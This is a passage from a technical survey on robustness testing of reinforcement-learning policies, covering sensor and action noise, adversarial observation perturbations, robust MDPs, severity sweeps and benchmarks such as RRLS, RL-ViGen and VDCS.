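| None | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 (15.7%) | 3,790 (65.9%) |
| 0.15 | 616 (10.7%) | 3,072 (53.4%) |

According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documentation, this robot's episodes never end early and last 1,000 steps by default. With observation noise of 0.10, its average reward per step over 1,000 steps fell from 5.75 to 0.90, so it made much less progress in the same number of steps. On Walker2d, the same noise could also end episodes early by making the robot fall, so the percentage drop in reward on one robot is a poor guide to the drop on the other.

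The lower level of observation noise already removed 84% of the return, so we cannot tell from these results where the decline begins. Tests at 0.01 and 0.03 would help locate it. It is also unclear which kind of noise does more additional harm as it increases. Raising the level from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered the return by 718 points with action noise and 285 with observation noise, but observation noise removed a larger share of the return left at 0.10 (32%, compared with 19% for action noise).

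### How large is 0.1?

Wibowo and colleagues warn that noise with the same standard deviation may not change actions and observations equally strongly. The table therefore doesn't establish that the policy tolerates noisy actions better than noisy observations. An action in HalfCheetah is six numbers between −1 and 1, so noise of 0.1 is 5% of each number's full range. The observations are angles, heights and speeds, which have different units and vary by different amounts.

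Suppose a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians while the robot runs, and its speed has a standard deviation of 5 radians per second. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both readings, it is 20% of the normal variation in the angle but only 2% of the normal variation in the speed. Expressing the noise as a fraction of each sensor's noise-free standard deviation makes it easier to compare across sensors.

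Observation noise and action noise of the same size are not directly comparable, because the policy can amplify or reduce an observation error when it computes an action. If a policy changes its action by 4 for each unit of change in a reading, an observation error of 0.1 becomes an action error of 0.4. Limits on the actions can also weaken action noise. If the policy already commands the maximum of 1 and the simulator clips larger values, positive errors have no effect. For a fairer comparison, a tester can add noise to recorded observations, measure how much the policy's actions change, and then apply action noise of that size.

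The number itself may also be ambiguous, though a standard deviation is the better-supported reading. Gu and colleagues call the noise parameter a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, in their general description of the benchmark. But they call 0.1 a standard deviation in their account of the HalfCheetah experiment, as Wibowo and colleagues do. The sample code in Robust-Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor* documentation also passes the parameter to a Python function that expects a standard deviation. If 0.1 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.316, and the step from 0.10 to 0.15 would increase the noise by 22% instead of 50%.

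For an agent built on a language model, the observation may be a web page or the output of a program, so the standard deviation of the noise has no obvious meaning. The tester can instead specify a kind of error and its frequency, for example that 5% of database queries return an outdated record. The error also has to leave the task unchanged. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction changes what the agent should do, so an agent that follows the altered instruction has not necessarily failed a noise test.

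### Where the noise enters

Many training programs normalise the observations, subtracting each sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation so that all inputs vary on a similar scale. Noise of 0.1 has a different effect when added before this step than when added after it. The table uses the two joint sensors from the example above.

| Sensor | Clean standard deviation | Size in the policy's input if noise enters before normalisation | Equivalent sensor error if noise enters after normalisation |
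|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Joint speed | 5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Adding the noise after normalisation, rather than before, halves the disturbance to the angle and makes the disturbance to the speed five times larger. In the Robust-Gymnasium sample code, the simulator adds the noise before it returns the observation, so the noise comes before any normalisation in the agent's own program.

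The tester should also freeze the averages and standard deviations that the program uses to normalise observations. If the program keeps updating them during the test, it will gradually subtract any constant error, and the test will underestimate how much that error harms performance.

When the policy receives a stack of recent frames, the tester must similarly choose whether to add noise before or after stacking. Noise added before stacking gives each frame one error, which the frame keeps while it remains in the stack, as with a real camera. Noise added after stacking gives every frame a new error at every step. With a stack of four, a policy that also has memory then receives four independent readings of the same moment and can halve the error by averaging them, which it could not do with a real sensor.

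A third possibility is to add the same error to every frame in the stack. The positions are then wrong, but the differences between them are correct, so the policy can still estimate speed. With a separate error on each frame, speed estimates are much less accurate. If a joint sensor has noise of 0.01 radians and the frames are 0.05 seconds apart, the speed computed from two frames has an error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.01 / 0.05$, or 0.28 radians per second.

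### Shape and timing

"Gaussian noise" can mean a separate random error for each sensor or one error shared by all of them. The Robust-Gymnasium sample code draws one random number per step and adds it to every sensor, so all the readings are too high or too low together. That code appears to be for a four-legged robot, so it doesn't show which kind of noise the HalfCheetah runs used, but the two kinds can have very different effects. If a policy computes an action by adding up 17 readings, each with a weight of 1 or −1, separate errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 produce an action error with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{17}$, or 0.41, whatever the signs. A shared error of the same size produces 1.7 if all the weights are 1, but only 0.1 if nine are 1 and eight are −1.

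The size of the noise can also depend on the reading. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation* (2023) describes an earlier training technique, random amplitude scaling, that multiplies the state by a random number. A factor of 1.2 raises a reading of 0.5 by 0.1 and a reading of 5 by 1, but leaves a reading of zero unchanged. This error is more like that of a badly calibrated instrument than electrical noise.

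The mean of the noise also matters. Gu and colleagues suggest uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 as one test for standard algorithms. These errors are always positive, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.17, so the test mainly shifts the readings upwards. It therefore cannot serve as a stronger version of the Gaussian test, whose errors average zero.

Noise need not affect every step. The example in Robust-Gymnasium's *Quick Start* guide sets the interval between disturbances to 500 steps, which alters only two observations in a 1,000-step episode. A policy could keep nearly all of its score in such a test and still fail with noise at every step. In Gu and colleagues' tests on the four-legged robot Ant, observation noise of the same size lowered the return more when applied every 50 steps than every 100.

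### Independent noise and constant offsets

Some errors last for the whole episode, for example when a camera is mounted slightly crooked. A policy can average out independent noise but not a constant offset. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 cm and the object stays still, the average of nine readings has an error of about 1 cm. With an offset of 3 cm, the average is still 3 cm off after nine hundred readings. To correct the offset, the policy needs other evidence, such as a finger touching the object sooner than expected from the camera's estimate.

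In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a robotic hand that holds two parts at once and fits them together, for example by putting a cap on a bottle or a plunger into a syringe. The policy receives the hand's 22 joint angles and estimates of each part's position and direction. In training, the estimates had noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm along each axis. In simulated tests, Pei and colleagues varied the size of this noise and, in a second series, added an offset that stayed constant throughout each episode.

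They report that performance on the bottle and syringe tasks stayed above 60% even under relatively strong noise, such as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm. This percentage is based on the reward for bringing the parts together, not on the success rate. The policy had also trained with Gaussian noise, but at a third of that level. On the syringe task, larger offsets made the policy score lower than one that received only the joint angles, without estimates of the parts' positions.

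An offset test also has to specify whether the two parts share the offset. If the camera shows both parts 3 cm too far to the left, their relative position is still correct, which matters most for fitting them together. If only the cap appears 3 cm too far to the left, the policy will aim for the wrong place.

### Losses that no policy can avoid

Noise removes information, so even the best possible policy may score lower. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be behind the left or right door, and a noisy sensor indicates the correct door 80% of the time. A policy could always succeed with a clean sensor, but no policy can succeed more than 80% of the time with one noisy reading. A policy whose success rate falls from 100% to 80% in this test is therefore still doing as well as possible.

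More readings raise this limit if their errors are independent. The majority of three readings is correct when all three are correct or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The best possible success rate is therefore 89.6% with three readings and 94.2% with five. If the sensor is instead right or wrong for the whole episode, three readings always agree and the best possible rate stays at 80%.

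Waiting for more readings may also carry a penalty. If the correct door gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives nothing, two extra readings raise the expected reward from 8 to 8.96. They are worth taking only if the penalty for each is less than 0.48. A policy that acts at once may therefore be optimal, even though a slower one would choose the right door more often.

Researchers usually can't calculate this limit for a large simulator. The clean score is an upper bound if it is the best attainable with full information, but it may be far above the limit. Training another policy with memory under the same noise gives a lower bound, because the score it reaches is attainable.

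### What memory recovered

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) measured how much memory helps agents pursue new rewards. Like the agents with successor features, these agents trained without rewards and received examples of the task afterwards. In the basic method, FB, one network learns to predict which future states each behaviour leads to, and another infers the task from the examples.

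Jeen and colleagues disturbed the observations of three simulated bodies, Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, in two ways. They added Gaussian noise to the state in the noisy version and replaced the whole state with zeros 20% of the time in the flickering version. They call the noise parameter, 0.2, a variance but write it with the usual symbol for a standard deviation. If 0.2 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.45.

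They compared basic FB with a version that received the four most recent observations and actions, and with a version that had a trained memory covering 32 steps. The reference was FB trained with the full, clean state. Basic FB scored less than half the reference score in five of the six combinations of body and disturbance. Stacking four observations raised scores on Walker and Quadruped but lowered them on Cheetah. The version with memory did about as well as stacking on Walker and better on the other two bodies. On Quadruped, it came close to the reference, so most of the original loss there was avoidable.

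The type of memory also mattered. The successful version used a gated recurrent unit, a small network that updates a summary of the past at every step. Replacing it with a transformer or a structured state-space model, two other designs for processing sequences, lowered the score on the flickering Walker. Training collapsed when both of FB's main networks used one of these replacements.

The agents in these experiments also trained on disturbed observations, so the results do not measure how a policy copes with unexpected noise. Noise can reduce performance by preventing an agent from recognising its current state or from identifying the task from the examples. Jeen and colleagues separated these effects on Walker by disturbing the inputs of one network at a time, whereas disturbing all the inputs at once measures both effects together.

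The policy also has to use memory differently for flickering and Gaussian noise. It can easily recognise a reading of all zeros as missing and rely on the previous reading, but a Gaussian error can look like a real change in posture. If losses are independent, the chance that all four stacked readings are missing is only $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, whereas Gaussian noise affects every reading.

### Worst-case errors

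Testing with random noise seldom reveals a policy's weakest point. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a worst-case test with a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which adds an adversary to the ordinary process. For each true state $s$, the adversary may show the policy any false state in a set $B(s)$. For a position sensor, this set could be every position within 10 cm of the true one. Without such a limit, the problem can become trivial, since the adversary could hide all useful information.

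For a fixed policy, the strongest adversary chooses the false state $\hat{s}$ that leads to the lowest expected return. The worst-case value of a state satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses its action from $\hat{s}$, while the transition probability $p$ and reward $R$ use the true state $s$. In a small problem, a computer can solve this equation by repeated calculation. In a large one, the tester can train the adversary by reinforcement learning, since the frozen policy and the simulator together form an environment. The adversary's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward.

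Zhang and colleagues prove that, against the strongest adversary, there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. A small example shows why. At each step, the true state is left or right with equal probability. The agent earns 1 for moving in the direction that matches the true state and 0 otherwise. The adversary can show the agent either state.

| Policy | Worst-case reward in the left state | Worst-case reward in the right state |
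|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Always go left | 1 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy that follows the sensor performs perfectly until an adversary is added, which makes it useless. No policy can earn 1 in both states, so the best choice depends on where the episode starts. No deterministic policy matches or beats the random one in both states, although randomness is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. A tester can still rank policies by what they earn on average over a stated distribution of starting states.

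Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the damage from how much the permitted errors can change the policy's action probabilities. The limit is this largest change, measured as total variation distance, multiplied by

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, the return cannot exceed 100 times $R_{\max}$, so the limit gives useful information only when action probabilities change by less than about 0.5 percentage points. It is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee for a typical policy.

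### Why a weak adversary proves little

The tester rarely knows whether an adversary is the strongest one possible. If the true worst-case return is 500 but the adversary only lowers the return to 3,000, the poor search makes the policy look more robust than it is. As with a search over friction values, the lowest return that any attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

Deliberate errors can affect even a simple policy much more than random ones. If a policy adds up 17 readings, each wrong by at most 0.1, the worst errors all push in the same direction and change the action by 1.7. Independent uniform errors within the same limits partly cancel out, so the change in the action has a standard deviation of 0.24.

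Many attacks use the policy's own network to choose which errors to add to the agent's observations. A simple one takes a single step in the direction that most changes the network's output, but it can miss combinations of errors that a longer search would find. Other attacks rely on the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training. Zhang and colleagues found that the critic can be a poor guide and designed two attacks that do not need the original one. One trains its own estimate of future reward, and the other searches for errors that change the policy's action as much as possible.

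Gu and colleagues tried a language model as the adversary. Their sample prompt contains the current observation, the current and previous rewards, and an instruction to revise the observation slightly. On Ant, the model's changes lowered PPO's return more than uniform noise from the same range did. Because the prompt does not include the policy's network and the model does not learn from the results of earlier attacks, the policy's worst-case return could be much lower than its return under this attack.

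### Training with noise

Gu and colleagues ran PPO on HalfCheetah in two setups, one with noise in both training and testing and one with noise only in testing. The table at the start of this section shows returns from the second setup. Performance fell quickly as noise increased in both setups, and faster when the policy had trained without noise. These experiments used three random seeds.

A policy trained with noise can learn how much weight to give its sensor readings. Suppose a joint angle varies around zero, and both the angle and the sensor noise have a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are Gaussian, the best estimate of the true angle is half the reading. A policy that learns this will react less to false readings, but it will also treat a clean reading of 0.4 as 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best estimate is 96% of the reading, so the error on clean observations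 is small. A tester should therefore also run the noise-trained policy with clean observations.

Published evidence is mixed on whether training with noise lowers an agent's performance in clean conditions. Gu and colleagues tested PCRPO, an algorithm that trains policies under safety limits, on Walker2d. It performed better when they added noise to the actions or the safety signal during training than when they added none, but its reward fell when they added noise to the observations. On HalfCheetah, adding noise to the reward also led to higher clean returns, but that experiment compared separately trained policies and did not test noisy sensors.

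In the hand experiment by Pei and colleagues, the policy trained with 1 cm of noise coped fairly well with 3 cm. The training noise may have helped, but the experiment does not establish this, because none of the four variants in the comparison isolated its effect. Those variants lacked the estimates of the parts' positions, the recurrent memory or one part of the reward. Pei and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory of its own joint angles may explain the result.

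Training against deliberate errors is harder. Zhang and colleagues report that simply adding adversarial observations to the training data made training unstable and lowered performance in most environments, or did little against strong attacks. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an earlier attempt they cite raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

Their own method instead penalises a policy during training if its action probabilities change much between a state and the permitted false states near it. They tested it on ten environments and report much better results under strong attacks, and higher scores on clean observations in several environments. The protection depends on which false states are permitted during training. Training a policy to ignore errors of up to 0.1 does not give it the same protection against an offset of 0.5, and if the permitted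 set is too wide, the penalty can discourage the policy from reacting to real changes.

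## Testing under changed physics and appearance

Even with perfect sensors, a walking robot can fall if its body is heavier than in training, and a policy that works from images can fail if someone moves the camera. Testers check for such failures by changing the simulator itself. A *severity sweep* repeats the test at many values to locate the point where the policy begins to fail, which a score at one changed value, such as half the usual friction, cannot do.

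### Running a severity sweep

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one parameter, such as body mass, friction or camera angle, and leave everything else at its default.
2. Write down the range of values that the agent met in training, which may be a single value.
3. Freeze the policy and run it for the same number of episodes at several values, some inside that range and some on either side of it.
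4. Plot the average score against the parameter and mark the training range on the plot.

The default value should be one of the test points, so that the clean score comes from the same program as the others.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) ran sweeps of this kind on five simulated robots. They trained each policy for 3 million steps with default physics, then multiplied either all body masses or all friction coefficients by a constant. Each curve averages ten training runs. The ranges differ between robots, with masses up to about 16 times the default for the four-legged Ant but only about twice for Hopper.

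A change in mass is not equivalent to a change in gravity, although the two have been compared. A heavier body also has more inertia, so the same motors accelerate it more slowly, which stronger gravity alone would not cause. A shift protocol should therefore state which simulator parameters changed.

A test report should also state how often the physical conditions changed. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) separates noise, which varies at every time step, from parameters such as mass, which stay fixed throughout a test environment. Robust-Gymnasium (Gu and colleagues) lets the tester alter wind, friction or a robot's torso length at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. If friction varies between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step, bad steps alternate with good ones, so the changes may have little effect on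 the robot. Friction that stays at 0.5 for a whole episode makes the robot walk on a slippery floor from start to finish.

### Three summaries of the curve

Readers usually want one number instead of a curve. The table gives invented success rates for two walking policies, both trained with body masses between 0.5 and 1.5 times the default.

| Mass multiplier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
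|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 95% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Policy B | 70% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 55% | 30% |

The tester can summarise each curve by the area under it, estimated by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the curve's mean height, which is 68% for policy A and 63% for policy B. Policy B has the higher minimum, at 30% compared with 0% for policy A.

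The third summary is the severity at which the policy no longer solves the task, which depends on the success rate required. If the policy has to succeed in at least half of its episodes, policy A solves the task at masses up to about 2.33 times the default and policy B at masses up to 2.6 times. If it has to succeed in 80%, policy A solves the task up to 1.75 times the default, and policy B doesn't solve it at any mass. The tester should choose the required success rate before seeing the curves.

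All three summaries depend on the range to some extent. Suppose the tester extends the sweep to a multiplier of 4, and both policies fail completely from 3.5 onwards. The lowest point is now 0% for both, and policy A's lead in mean height shrinks from 5 points to 1.4. The failure thresholds stay the same. The area barely changes, which is why Stanton and colleagues prefer the area to the lowest point.

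Their argument assumes that a failed episode scores about zero. On Walker2d, a robot that merely stands still earns 1,000, so masses at which it can stand but not walk still add to the area. They also divide each area by that of a policy trained without any protection. A ratio of 1.1 can mean that the curve falls later, or that it is 10% higher everywhere and falls just as early. Readers need to see the curve itself to tell which.

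### Robust Markov decision processes

A sweep over one parameter cannot cover every combination of mass, friction and other properties. Robust reinforcement learning describes such combinations with a *robust Markov decision process*. It replaces the single transition function with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every transition function that the designer wants the policy to withstand. The value of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is its expected return under the least favourable member of the set:

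$$v^\pi_{\mathcal{P}}(s) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} v^\pi_p(s)$$

To find a policy with a high worst-case value, an algorithm can start from a guess $v_0$ and repeatedly apply the robust Bellman equation:

$$v_{n+1}(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_n(s')\right]$$

For example, suppose a robot can take a short step for a reward of 1 or a long step for a reward of 3. The next state is worth 10 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls, and the discount factor is 0.9. On the usual floor, it stays upright 90% of the time with either step, so the short step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 and the long one 11.1. On the worst floor in the set, it stays upright after 80% of short steps but only 50% of long ones. The short step is then worth 8.2 and the long one 7.5, so the robust choice is the short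 step.

In the *dynamic* model, which the equation describes, an adversary can choose a new transition function at every step, after seeing the state and the action. In the *static* model, one transition function applies for the whole episode, as when a floor has the same friction everywhere. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRLS* that the two models give the same worst-case values in an idealised setting where the uncertainty set is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if the adversary's choice in one situation doesn't limit its choices in others. Sets of masses and frictions are not rectangular, because the same mass affects how the robot moves in every posture.

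A worst-case score can be much lower if an adversary can change the physics partway through a test than if the physics stays fixed. Suppose a robot's course consists of a climb and a slide. On a slippery floor, the robot earns 2 on the climb and 10 on the slide, and on a rough floor it earns 10 on the climb and 2 on the slide. Its total is 12 on either floor. An adversary that makes the floor slippery for the climb and rough for the slide reduces the total to 4, although no real floor would change this way. A tester therefore has to state whether a worst-case score allows the physics to change during the test.

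### The Robust RL Suite

Zouitine and colleagues' Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) tests policies on six simulated robots while varying physical parameters within ranges called uncertainty sets. Most of the robots have sets with one, two and three parameters. Walker's largest set varies floor friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (default 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (default 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (default 3.93). In a static test, RRLS runs the policy several times at each point on an evenly spaced grid over the set. Ten values for each of Walker's three parameters would give 1,000 environments. The average-case score is the mean over the grid, and the worst-case score is the lowest result.

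Zouitine and colleagues trained five methods on five of the robots for 5 million steps, with ten random seeds, and tested them on the three-parameter sets. They trained TD3, a standard algorithm, with default physics. Domain randomisation draws new parameters for each training episode. The other three methods train against an adversary, which chooses the physical parameters in M2TD3, pushes the robot in RARL and interferes with its actions in NR-MDP. The scores below are averages over the five robots, scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

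| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score and domain randomisation has the best average, as expected from what each optimises. RARL does better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average. Scores are improvements over TD3, relative to M2TD3's improvement, so they do not show whether any of the robots walked well. Some differences are also uncertain. In the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3's worst-case gain is 1 by definition, but the reported spread is 3.32.

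The average depends strongly on the ranges. HalfCheetah's default torso mass is 6.36 and its range runs from 0.1 to 7.0, so about nine tenths of an evenly spaced mesh makes the torso lighter. Ant's default is 0.33 and its range runs from 0.1 to 3.0, so about nine tenths of the mesh makes it heavier. A high average therefore mostly reflects performance with a lighter torso in HalfCheetah and a heavier one in Ant. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 train on parameters from the uncertainty set, so the test lies within their training range but mostly outside TD3's.

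The worst-case score from a mesh can be too high if the true minimum lies between mesh points, but measurement error biases the score downward. If a policy's true return were 3,000 in all 1,000 environments and each measured average had an error with a standard deviation of 100, the lowest average would typically be about 2,680. Rerunning the apparently worst environment with fresh episodes removes this bias.

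RRLS also supports dynamic tests, in which a policy faces the adversary that trained with it. On HalfCheetah, RARL's policy scored −74 and NR-MDP's scored 10,990. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these scores, because the two adversaries have different powers. A low score may come from a weak policy or a strong adversary.

Fixed ranges make results from different papers easier to compare. For instance, *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) lists the same two- and three-parameter ranges for Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. However, the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

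### Changing the transition probabilities directly

A 20% increase in mass and a 20% decrease in friction have no common scale. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, avoid this problem by changing the transition probabilities themselves. They rewrote the games PacMan, Pong and Breakout so that a program could list every state and calculate the probability of each transition. Before each game, they add Gaussian noise to these probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1:

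$$T_\delta(s_j \mid s_i, a) = \frac{|S|\, p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the original probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ after action $a$, $\delta_{ij}$ is the noise and $|S|$ is the number of states. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the mild test and 0.5 in the strong one. It allows moves that are impossible in the original game, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square.

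The formula can produce negative probabilities when an impossible move receives negative noise, so a program needs a rule for handling them. If it sets them to zero and the game has many states, impossible moves together receive about 4% of the probability in the mild test and 17% in the strong one. The factor $|S|$ keeps these shares about the same in small and large games, which would make the amount of change comparable between them.

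Changes of equal size can still differ in difficulty. Moving 4% of the probability to states where a ghost catches PacMan hurts performance more than moving it to states where the ghost is far away. The method also works only when a program can list all the states, which rules out the walking robots. Bono and colleagues found that in several of their 60 game variants, agents trained without noise outscored agents trained in the noisy game. Training under the test conditions therefore does not always give the best score.

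### Changed appearance in RL-ViGen

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for image-based policies, covering driving, indoor navigation, walking, robot arms and a robotic hand. An agent trains in one fixed scene. The tester then freezes the policy and runs it with different colours, lighting, camera views, scene layouts or robot bodies, though not every task supports all of these. Yuan and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds.

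In a set of tasks called Adroit, the robotic hand has to open a door, use a hammer and turn a pen. Yuan and colleagues changed the colours in the scene, replaced the background with a moving video or changed the camera. The table gives the success rates that Wibowo and colleagues list for the easy and hard versions of each test.

| Method | End of training | Colours, easy / hard | Video, easy / hard | Camera, easy / hard |
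|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 65% / 60% | 66% / 56% | 71% / 16% |
| SGQN | 89% | 62% / 32% | 66% / 32% | 73% / 51% |
| SRM | 67% | 59% / 37% | 50% / 34% | 61% / 13% |
| SVEA | 51% | 42% / 23% | 34% / 20% | 42% / 9.9% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.2% | 61% / 22% |

PIE-G loses about 30% of its training score under hard colour changes and 81% under hard camera changes. SGQN loses more under the colour changes (64%) than under the camera changes (43%). These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published learning curves.

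PIE-G uses an image-processing network already trained on a large collection of photographs. SGQN learns to focus on the pixels that matter most for its decisions. Yuan and colleagues believe this helps it track the shapes and positions of objects when the camera moves. This explanation is plausible, but the scores alone don't show whether it is correct.

The ranking again depends on whether agents are compared by their average or their lowest score. Over the three hard tests, PIE-G has the higher average (44% against 38% for SGQN), but SGQN has the higher minimum (32% against 16%). PIE-G is the better choice if the camera is certain to stay fixed in place, and SGQN is better if people are likely to knock it.

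### Why "easy" and "hard" are not units

VRL3, the algorithm the other Adroit methods build on, scores 0% under easy colour changes and 22% under hard camera changes. The labels "easy" and "hard" rank versions within one test, so they can't be used to compare the size of changes across tests.

Even within a test, a higher difficulty level may add a different kind of change. In the robot-arm tasks, the easy level changes the background's appearance, the medium level adds moving lights and a new arm colour, and the hard level adds a video background. From medium to hard, SGQN's return falls from 146 to 142, while SRM's falls from 156 to 64. These drops reflect how each method copes with video more than how sensitive it is to severity in general.

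The hard camera test on Adroit similarly changes the camera's position, direction and field of view together, so we can't tell which change caused PIE-G's fall from 71% to 16%. A sweep over camera angle alone, say from 0 to 40 degrees in steps of 5, would show the angle at which PIE-G stops working. That angle may differ between tasks, but another laboratory could at least reproduce the sweep.

Changing a robot's body changes both how it looks and how it moves in response to the same command. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the arm used in training with two other arm models, all seven methods that Wibowo and colleagues compare lost between 75% and 84% of their training scores. To separate the effects of appearance and physics, a tester would have to repaint the original arm to look like a replacement arm and test again.

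### Corruptions held out from training

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested agents on image damage that keeps changing during an episode. Their benchmark, VDCS, degrades each image with rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light or compression errors. At every step, it keeps the current type of damage with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise switches to another, so each type lasts five steps on average. All methods receive the same sequence of damage.

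Across eight control tasks, the agent DreamerV3 had a mean return of 769 with clean images and 562 with damaged ones. Fang and colleagues then added ACO-MoE, a network that repairs each image before the agent receives it, and the return rose to 730, recovering 81.2% of the loss. But ACO-MoE had trained on the same seven types of damage, so the test didn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

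The agent with repair was tested on six families of image changes that were absent from its training. It kept between 70% and 97% of its clean return, depending on the family. Judging how much the repair contributed requires a comparison with the unrepaired agent on the same six families. DreamerV3 kept 73% of its return in the main test without repair, so a figure of 70% does not by itself show that the repair worked.

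VDCS varies the type of damage much more than its severity. Each type has a base severity, which the test varies by at most 10%. Like "easy" and "hard", these severities have no common unit. At its base severity of 0.7, low light reduces brightness to 44% of normal, while compression at 0.7 lowers the image quality setting to 34. Testing each type separately over a range of severities would show how much damage the repair can handle.

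Fang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on two placing tasks. Its success rate fell from 100% to at most 10% under motion blur or under dim light with added noise, and repair raised it to between 75% and 95%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials.

### When learning continues after the change

If an agent goes on learning, its score after a change depends on how well the old policy copes, how fast the agent learns something better and how long the tester waits. Wibowo and colleagues combine several of these in their *shift adaptation score* (SAS), which runs from 0 to 1. In their grid-world experiment, described earlier, it uses these quantities:

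- $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ are the mean success rates over the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.
- $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the success rate at the end, and $\Delta$ is its rise from the lowest point after the change.
- $T$ is the number of episodes until the success rate, after its lowest point, reaches 0.9. It is 0 if no recovery is necessary and 150 if the agent never gets there.

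The first step adjusts the mean after the change towards the mean before it:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}})$$

The score is then

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T}{150}(1 - \Delta)(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}$$

For DQN with moving obstacles, the average values are $Z_{\text{pre}} = 0.958$, $Z_{\text{post}} = 0.804$, $Z_{\text{end}} = 0.912$, $\Delta = 0.252$ and $T = 91$. These averages give $Z_{\text{final}} = 0.829$ and a score of 0.836. Wibowo and colleagues report 0.837, the average of the scores from five runs.

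| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Field of view | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Obstacles begin to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| Rounded network outputs | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

Each algorithm comes first in at least one row, so a test of only one kind of change would favour whichever algorithm suits that change. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The scores use success rates rather than returns. This matters in the reward test, where lowering the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1 would reduce the return even if the agent behaved as before.

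The formula can give a higher score to an agent whose performance drops more. Suppose two agents both succeed in half of their episodes after the change and never recover. If the first had succeeded in every episode before the change and the second in 60%, the first scores 0.385 and the second 0.344. Comparing $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ directly is therefore a better way to assess the damage.

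The control runs without the change show that comparing with $Z_{\text{pre}}$ can understate the damage. Over all 400 episodes, DQN's mean success rate was 0.687 in the control runs and 0.616 when the obstacles began to move. The first 250 episodes were the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.071 comes entirely from the last 150. Averaged over those 150 episodes, the difference is 0.071 × 400 / 150, or about 0.19, while the before-and-after comparison gives only 0.15.

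### What a 50-episode average does to the results

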